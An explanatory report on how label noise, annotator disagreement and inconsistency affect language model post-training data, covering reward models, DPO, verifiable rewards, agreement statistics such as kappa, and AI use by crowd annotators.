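# How label noise and inconsistent annotation limit language model training data

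## What are the labels in language model training, and how can they be wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller and more deliberately chosen dataset to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

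Most post-training data has labels, which are judgements attached to training examples. A label can be a response worth imitating, a mark for the better of two responses, or the correct answer to a problem. Some labels come from annotators, the people developers pay to write, rate or compare responses, and many now come from other models. The data contains label noise when its labels differ from the judgements it should record.

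Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the opening words of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then went on to Florida's governor, a gambling law and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Web text has quality problems too, and there is far more of it than of the data used in later training, as Shen, Sharma and Qin observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024). But nobody attaches a judgement to each passage of web text, and the subject here is the labelled data that developers use after pretraining.

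The stages after pretraining have changed since 2022, when OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on example responses, trained a second model on human comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning. The stages for the open model in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) are fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which also learns from comparisons, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which learns from problems with checkable answers. The companies behind the leading commercial models run many more rounds and do not publish the full details, so outsiders know more about the kinds of labels than the amounts.

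### Example responses

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. It quotes a person asking an assistant for help setting up an outdoor running routine.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs the request with one example response, perhaps a four-week plan that alternates walking and running. Training uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but scores the model only on the tokens of the response, so the label is the whole response. If the plan is unsafe for a beginner, or if a good coach would first have asked how fit the person is, training still raises the probability of every token in the response.

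In 2022 people wrote most of these responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned InstructGPT on roughly 13,000 prompts with human-written responses (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Models now write most of them. According to Lambert, strong models write better responses than most human writers can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them with synthetic responses, meaning responses written by a model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, draws on several datasets whose responses came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

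### Preference pairs and the reward model

An example response gives the model something to copy but nothing to avoid. A preference pair provides both, with one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. For the running request, one response might be the four-week plan and the other a paragraph of general encouragement. Developers collect labels in this form partly because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

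The label records only which plan the annotator preferred, and both plans may be poor or both excellent. The dataset also omits much of what the annotator thought. Some projects ask annotators to rate their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then reduce the answer to a single bit before training. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses to the same prompt in one sitting, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

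Preference labels no longer come only from people. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists three sources: human annotators, previously trained reward models, and AI systems that judge responses. Lambert reports that academic studies find synthetic preference labels about as good as human ones, while the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows what mix of human and synthetic labels they use.

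A reward model turns the pairs into a general scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a modified output, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. To connect rewards with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

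Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the running plan has a reward of 2 and the encouraging paragraph a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a judge prefers the plan is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

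The formula allows for disagreement. When the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favour the encouraging paragraph even though the plan has the higher reward. It treats a close call, a careless click and a real difference in taste as the same kind of label. It also assumes that every response has one position on a single scale of quality, which Lambert calls a useful approximation.

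In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Annotators take no part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the judgements in the preference pairs affected the final model only through the reward model's scores for responses that no annotator had read.

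DPO uses the same preference pairs but no separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as a reference and trains a second copy. For each pair, DPO compares each response's probability under the two copies, then adjusts the second copy to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, with the change in log probability from the frozen copy replacing the reward. The adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks the pair against the label, which makes training efficient when the label is right but gives extra weight to wrong labels.

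### Answer keys

No program can check a running plan, so RLVR can't use the original request. It can use a related question with a checkable answer, such as how many minutes a 5-kilometre run takes at 6 minutes per kilometre. The label here is the entry in the answer key, 30. The model writes several answers, and a short program called a verifier extracts the final number from each and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. For programming tasks, the answer key is a set of unit tests, small checks that run the model's code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results.

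Answer keys often come from existing problem sets. The OLMo-Detect model, for instance, trained on GSM8K and MATH, two public sets of mathematics problems, along with prompts from the Tülu 3 recipe. Lambert says RLVR makes hundreds or thousands of passes over the data, compared with one or two for supervised fine-tuning, so the model may be graded against the same wrong answer many times.

### Four ways for the data to be faulty

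The simplest fault is a wrong label. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a person asks how to study for a test efficiently. One response sensibly advises dividing up the material, reviewing it daily and sleeping enough. The other reads, in full, "That's a tough one." The label marks the second as better. To find such cases, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data and averaged the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. For this pair the average was −5.86, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a probability of about 0.3% that a judge would agree with the label. Agreement among reward models does not prove a label wrong, but here the error is obvious. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of preference pairs carry labels that disagree with the ground truth. Answer keys can be wrong too. If the key for the running question gives 36,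 the verifier rewards the wrong answer and not the right one. Even with a correct key, a verifier that looks for "30" may reject "half an hour".

Labels can also be inconsistent, meaning that the same item receives different labels from different annotators, or from one annotator at different times. For example, the two responses to the running request in the public dataset were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average difference in reward between them across the ten reward models was 0.0027, which implies a nearly even chance of either being preferred. Two careful people could label this pair in opposite ways, and it would be hard to call either of them mistaken. Inconsistency is easier to detect than error because it takes only a second label, not knowledge of the right answer. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however,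 because annotators may all make the same mistake.

Distribution mismatch is a systematic difference between the training examples and what the model produces or encounters in use, and it can occur even when every label is right. Ouyang and colleagues found one in the public datasets of their day, which concentrated on tasks that a program could grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Their own procedure had a gap too. The annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves, but many others came from OpenAI's customers, and for those the annotators had to guess what the user wanted. They were told to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, although users still send such requests. Mismatch also affects reward models, and Wang and colleagues note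 that one trained on a particular kind of data often judges poorly outside it.

The remaining fault occurs in synthetic responses. Suppose a developer asks a strong model to write the example response to the running request, and its plan has a beginner covering 40 kilometres in the first week. The response is fluent and neatly laid out, so it passes a quick inspection, and the new model learns to reproduce it. This could be classed as a wrong label, but it deserves separate treatment because of its scale. One model may write hundreds of thousands of examples and can repeat the same misjudgement wherever the topic comes up, whereas a team of forty people would make a variety of mistakes.

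### Random and systematic noise

Label errors can also be either random or systematic, and this difference can affect the trained model as much as the number of errors does. Random noise consists of errors unrelated to the content of the example, such as a misclick. Systematic noise consists of errors that follow some feature of the example, such as the length of a response. Shen and colleagues simulate random noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs, picked at random. The share of preference labels that are reversed is called the flip rate, written ε.

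Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of responses, each with a longer and a shorter response, and the longer one is really better in 500 of them. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, about 50 of the 100 wrong labels favour the longer response and about 50 the shorter, so the longer response still wins about 500 times. If the annotators are instead in a hurry and err only by choosing the longer response when the shorter one is better, the same 10% flip rate makes the longer response win 600 times. A reward model can then fit the labels better by giving credit for length itself, and another 1,000 pairs from the same annotators would only repeat the pattern. Lambert also lists formatting, flattery of the user and the opening words of a response among the features known to sway preference labels.

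A single label rarely shows which kind of noise produced it. The annotator who preferred "That's a tough one" may have clicked on the wrong side, but a preference for long answers cannot explain the choice, because the reply is short. Systematic noise is visible only across many labels, and comparing annotators with one another can miss it because those who share a bias will agree with each other.

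Some noise fits neither description neatly. Gao and colleagues simulate three types. The first is random flipping. In the second, errors become more likely as the two responses get closer in quality, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes for human judgements. The third imitates an imperfect reward model by adding a random amount to each response's score. The second and third types produce more errors on close pairs than on easy ones, but they don't favour any particular length or style. A real reward model's errors may favour one. For example, a model trained on the hurried annotators' labels would consistently overrate long responses. Experiments that inject only these three types of noise are therefore weak evidence about labels with a consistent bias.

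## How often do annotators disagree or make mistakes?

Developers usually check preference labels by having several people judge the same pair and counting how often they agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with long reports that AI research tools had written on open-ended questions. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, judged 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. On average, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs.

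Agreement was a little lower for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. *HREF* collected four labels per pair through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. It accepted only native English speakers with a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99%, yet agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from about 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task.

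The best-known figures are from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks online) who labelled the company's public dataset. That figure comes from about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

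The pairs that annotators compare have changed since 2022, so these numbers don't show that annotators have failed to improve. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors and kept only the two best for each question, which left their experts to choose between reports of similar quality.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time, so 72.6% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

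κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In preference labelling, responses are usually assigned to A and B arbitrarily, so annotators choose each about equally often and p_e is close to 0.5. Kappa for InstructGPT's annotators is therefore (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.428 for the experts in Lv and colleagues' study, which matches the reported value of Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

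Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all labels fall in one category. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance, so kappa was 0. This problem affects checks for rare faults, such as unsafe or unusable responses, but not balanced preference choices. In checks for rare faults, a low kappa may be a poor measure of how carefully people worked.

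*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.890 for about 40,000 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people. The rating scale and the weighting explain much of the gap. Annotators gave their preference on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and weighted kappa penalises large differences on that scale far more than small ones. If one person finds the first response slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, this counts as a small disagreement under weighted kappa, but the two labels become opposites when a developer reduces the scale to a binary choice.

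Filtering has the larger effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure for an earlier dataset and reports the kappa at each step. The raw labels, from three to five annotators per pair, had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Without changing any labels, the team then kept the three closest to one another for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Similarly, the kappa for helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2* (2024) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers added annotators and kept the three most in agreement.

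Keeping only the labels that agree raises measured agreement even if the labels are random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three will pick the same response, so keeping the three that match best would give perfect agreement on direction every time. Filtering may still improve a dataset, since it removes pairs that people cannot settle. But 0.890 measures agreement only among the labels that were kept, so the raw 0.489 is the better guide to how often people differ when they first read a pair.

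### From agreement to error

Disagreement is not the error rate either. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each annotator gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e². Together:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Setting this equal to 0.726 gives an e of about 0.16, which means each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, the two annotators disagree on about 27. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those, which makes nearly 14 errors apiece, and they make the same mistake on about 3 of the pairs where they agree. The same calculation gives about 17% for Lv and colleagues' experts. Their dataset takes the majority view of at least three experts, and under the same assumptions a majority of three would be wrong about 8% of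 the time.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers is harder to convert into an error rate because the two groups may not be equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups erred equally often, each was wrong about 25% of the time.

The calculation underestimates the error rate when annotators share a bias, because shared errors produce no disagreement, and when some pairs are much harder than others. If annotators were always right on easy pairs and guessed on hard ones, they would have to guess on about 55% of pairs to agree 72.6% of the time. They would then be wrong on about 27% of all pairs, not the estimated 16%. Pairs with no right answer have the opposite effect, because two people can disagree on them without either being mistaken.

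Published noise rates depend on what counts as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues support their estimate of 20 to 40% with rates from earlier work, where the ground truth may be, for example, the preferences of domain experts.

| Who or what judged | Dataset | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench, multi-turn questions | 19–37% |
| AI systems | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI systems | TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
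| AI systems | Chatbot Arena, open conversation | 22–36% |
| AI systems | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | about 28–30% |
| AI systems | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT, answers from web search | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

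The human range, 19 to 37% disagreement, comes from a single source, and the experts who supply the ground truth can also be wrong. If those experts erred as often as the people being tested, and independently of them, the error rate would be only 11 to 25%. On MT-Bench, the only dataset with both human and AI judges, the AI systems did about as well as the people. All of these rates date from 2024 or earlier, so the AI rows describe models that developers have long since replaced.

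### Where the mistakes come from

Some mistakes begin with the instructions. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links. They also chose which workers to keep by how well they wrote to the model, and did not screen anyone for labeling accuracy.

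*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives a rough measure of how much an unclear question lowers agreement. When crowd workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they gave a single overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7%. A worker choosing between a useful but risky answer and a cautious refusal has to decide how much each quality counts. The share of labels that passed spot checks, which covered a tenth of the data, also fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

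Annotators may also lack the knowledge a task requires. HelpSteer3-Preference sought annotators with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering work experience for code, and encouraged all annotators to check claims online. Much annotation work doesn't match people to tasks in this way. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% of survey respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training.

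Among the same respondents, more than half of those whose employers set an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid while they waited for tasks. Under these conditions, workers can lose money if they take the time to read two long responses carefully.

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, ran the survey with TechEquity, an advocacy group. Both campaign for better conditions for these workers, so they have an interest in the findings. The sample is small for such a large industry, and it includes people who rate search results as well as people who judge language models. The survey is good evidence that many workers feel rushed and unprepared, but it did not measure their errors, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong labels these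 conditions produce.

Other mistakes come from asking people to choose when they see little difference. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option when collecting HelpSteer2-Preference, to keep annotators from staying neutral and make them look for small differences. A forced choice can reflect a slight preference or a guess. Shen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that annotators agree less as two responses become closer in quality. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices on such pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days, and when their first preference had been slight, they chose the same side only 58.6% of the time.

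Small cues can influence annotators when the choice is close. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because of the reading order, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The company employing the annotators may also matter. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators employed by Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those employed by Translated mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, but the two companies also handled different prompts, so the cause is uncertain.

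### Annotators who use AI

When an annotator asks a chatbot which response is better, the resulting label is synthetic rather than human, and the dataset doesn't show the difference. The first measurements of this kind of substitution come from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for a 2019 study, and ran it on 46 new summaries.

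The classifier marked 21 of the summaries, or 46%, as machine-written. With a much stricter threshold, it still marked 15, or 33%. Records of keystrokes and pasting gave the classifier some support, since it marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The estimates are very uncertain because there were so few summaries, and their 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

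Newer estimates of language model use vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected language model use in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though every participant had an approval rating above 98%. They inferred use from signs such as pasted text and could not confirm it. Asking participants to avoid AI brought suspected use to zero on Prolific, while blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

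Researchers often have to guess whether crowd workers used a language model to write their answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language model use, most often because the answers had an AI-like style or the work was suspiciously fast. Six of the 44 left the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

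None of these works measured preference labels, where language model use is harder to detect because a click has no writing style. HelpSteer3-Preference banned annotators from using language models and asked them to justify each choice in a sentence or two, which gives reviewers some text to check. Comparing annotators with one another won't help much, because two people who consult the same chatbot will usually agree, even when it is wrong.

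Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September for the news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI. He drew on internal documents and interviewed three contractors, who spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

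The documents tell contractors who review other people's work to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on AI detection tools. They also tell reviewers not to tell the person they suspect why, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

Together, the letter, the documents and Mercor's statement are strong evidence that some annotators use AI and that employers remove some of them for it, but they do not show how common it is. One contractor's statement that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands is an impression, not a count, and the people who talk to a reporter are not a random sample. Annotators who were never caught do not appear in anyone's records. The accounts also do not show how many of the resulting labels were wrong, since a chatbot's choice may be as good as a hurried person's.

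A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If one annotator in a hundred chose at random, getting about half the labels wrong, and the rest erred 16% of the time, the overall error rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point. If that annotator always picked the worse response, it would rise by a little under one point. The true share of such annotators could be much higher or lower than one in a hundred, and one account isn't enough to estimate it.

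## When annotators disagree, is anyone wrong?

The error rates above assume that every pair has one right answer, so an annotator who picks the other response has made a mistake. But annotators may also disagree because they want different things from a response, in which case both are right. Or some may have no preference and choose only because the task requires it, in which case neither choice is right or wrong. Each of these three explanations calls for a different training label, and the votes alone rarely show which one applies.

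### Disagreement as error

If each pair has a true label, the annotators' votes are evidence about it, and the simplest way to use them is to take the majority. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, traces a more careful method to Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses the guess to estimate each annotator's error rate, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. A reliable minority can then outweigh an unreliable majority. Suppose six annotators who err 30% of the time choose response A, and four who err 5% of the time choose B. If their errors are independent, the votes favour B by about 800 to 1.

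This approach suits labels that record a fact. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often a name occurs in a document, which has only one correct answer. Strict instructions can also produce high agreement on matters of judgement, but the labels may then mean little. Kraus and Kroll describe a UCLA study that sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The coders agreed well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

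The amount of disagreement cannot show whether a dataset has right answers. If annotators err 16% of the time, the rate estimated above for InstructGPT's annotators, four of them will disagree on about half of all pairs even when every pair has a right answer. To learn more, someone has to read the pairs that annotators disagree on.

### Disagreement as legitimate variation

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that arises because more than one view is plausible, and argued that discarding it wastes information. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such variation in two preference datasets built mainly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those its developers dropped for high disagreement.

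Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as divided if annotators chose different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset.

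| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
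| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, with over 75% involving factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. An underspecified prompt has several valid readings. One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are valid readings of the request.

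The table is weaker evidence about the annotators than about the responses. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa was just under 0.6). A large difference in length could have divided annotators, but one of them may have picked the short response because of impatience that day, not a settled taste for brevity. In HelpSteer2, errors contributed to 24% of divided pairs, slightly more than underspecified prompts did. An annotator who misses a false statement and prefers the response containing it has made a mistake, whatever their tastes.

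Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on. One model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicted helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear winner than to the gap for a tie.

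A reward model that returns one number per response cannot represent disagreement between annotators well. When they are split over which of two responses is better, the model can give both nearly equal rewards, but it does the same when everybody finds the two equally good. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the gap between the rewards identifies pairs that divide annotators. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Single-number reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label.

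Their alternative predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean and a variance. A difference in reward between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, and that 23% will strongly prefer each response. Training fits these predictions to the labels people gave. On MultiPref this raised AUROC to 0.615, with almost no change in accuracy on individual labels. A related model that predicts the full spread of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both improve on guessing, but neither would reliably identify divided pairs.

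AI judges also picked winners when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, one judge did so for 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs with an agreed winner. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have refused, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. It also gave lower scores to responses that asked the user to clarify an unclear request than to responses that covered several interpretations. The language models in these experiments are about two years old, and newer judges may behave differently, but the limitation of a single reward remains because it comes from the format.

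### Answers without a preference behind them

Both explanations so far assume that an annotator's choice expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt this for a substantial part of preference data, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many people apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Psychologists call such an answer a non-attitude.

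Other answers do draw on real considerations, but people assemble them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of response: genuine preferences, and measurement artifacts, which occur when the annotator misreads the task or isn't paying attention. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

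Asking the same person again can help identify non-attitudes. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a usual choice and departs from it independently each time, the formula used earlier for two annotators gives a departure rate of 20%. Two people with identical usual choices would then also agree only 68% of the time. That is below the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's annotators, so much of the disagreement between people may be variation within each of them. The comparison is rough because the sample was tiny and the two groups judged different material. Xu and Jurgens cite more extensive evidence from Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

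Annotators are more consistent with themselves on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They repeated their own ratings closely, but agreement between annotators was modest, with Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.33 for similarity in meaning and 0.61 for similarity in form. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) suggests the same for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but chose just one in 83% of responses, and much of the variation was between individuals. The legitimate-variation account predicts that people will be consistent with themselves but differ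 from each other, although neither task asked for preferences.

#### The consistency tests

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers searched for near-identical items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, then narrowed the results to 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

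The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The search kept only inconsistent answers, so these shares do not describe annotation in general. The shares also depend on the researchers' view of which content anyone could have a preference about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference there, but carelessness would produce the same scores. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear, because the researchers report 19.9% of similar pairs in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix at the same similarity threshold.

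The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. They found seven suitable pairs, which gave 673 comparisons. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and on these, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of the comparisons the less harmful prompt was rated more than 15 points higher. In total, 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%, were strongly inconsistent.

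A higher figure in the same work, 35.7%, includes every difference of at least 15 points. The researchers classified over 100 of those 240 differences as going in the direction they expected, so 11.6% is the better estimate. Even that estimate depends on one researcher's judgement of which prompts were equivalent. Two requests for dangerous ways to run a nuclear reactor counted as equivalent, but annotators on average rated one 15 points more harmful, which suggests that many saw a real difference. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software are better evidence of inconsistency, because their average ratings were almost equal, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

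#### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm. They calculated an inconsistency ratio by dividing that variance by the variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings. Annotators with ratios above the median rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than annotators with ratios below it. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, and report that filtering them out flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

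Their appendix describes the test and gives a lower number. They simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if, in an average panel, most members rated it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. A better estimate of the effect of filtering alone is 11%, and that involves removing half the annotators.

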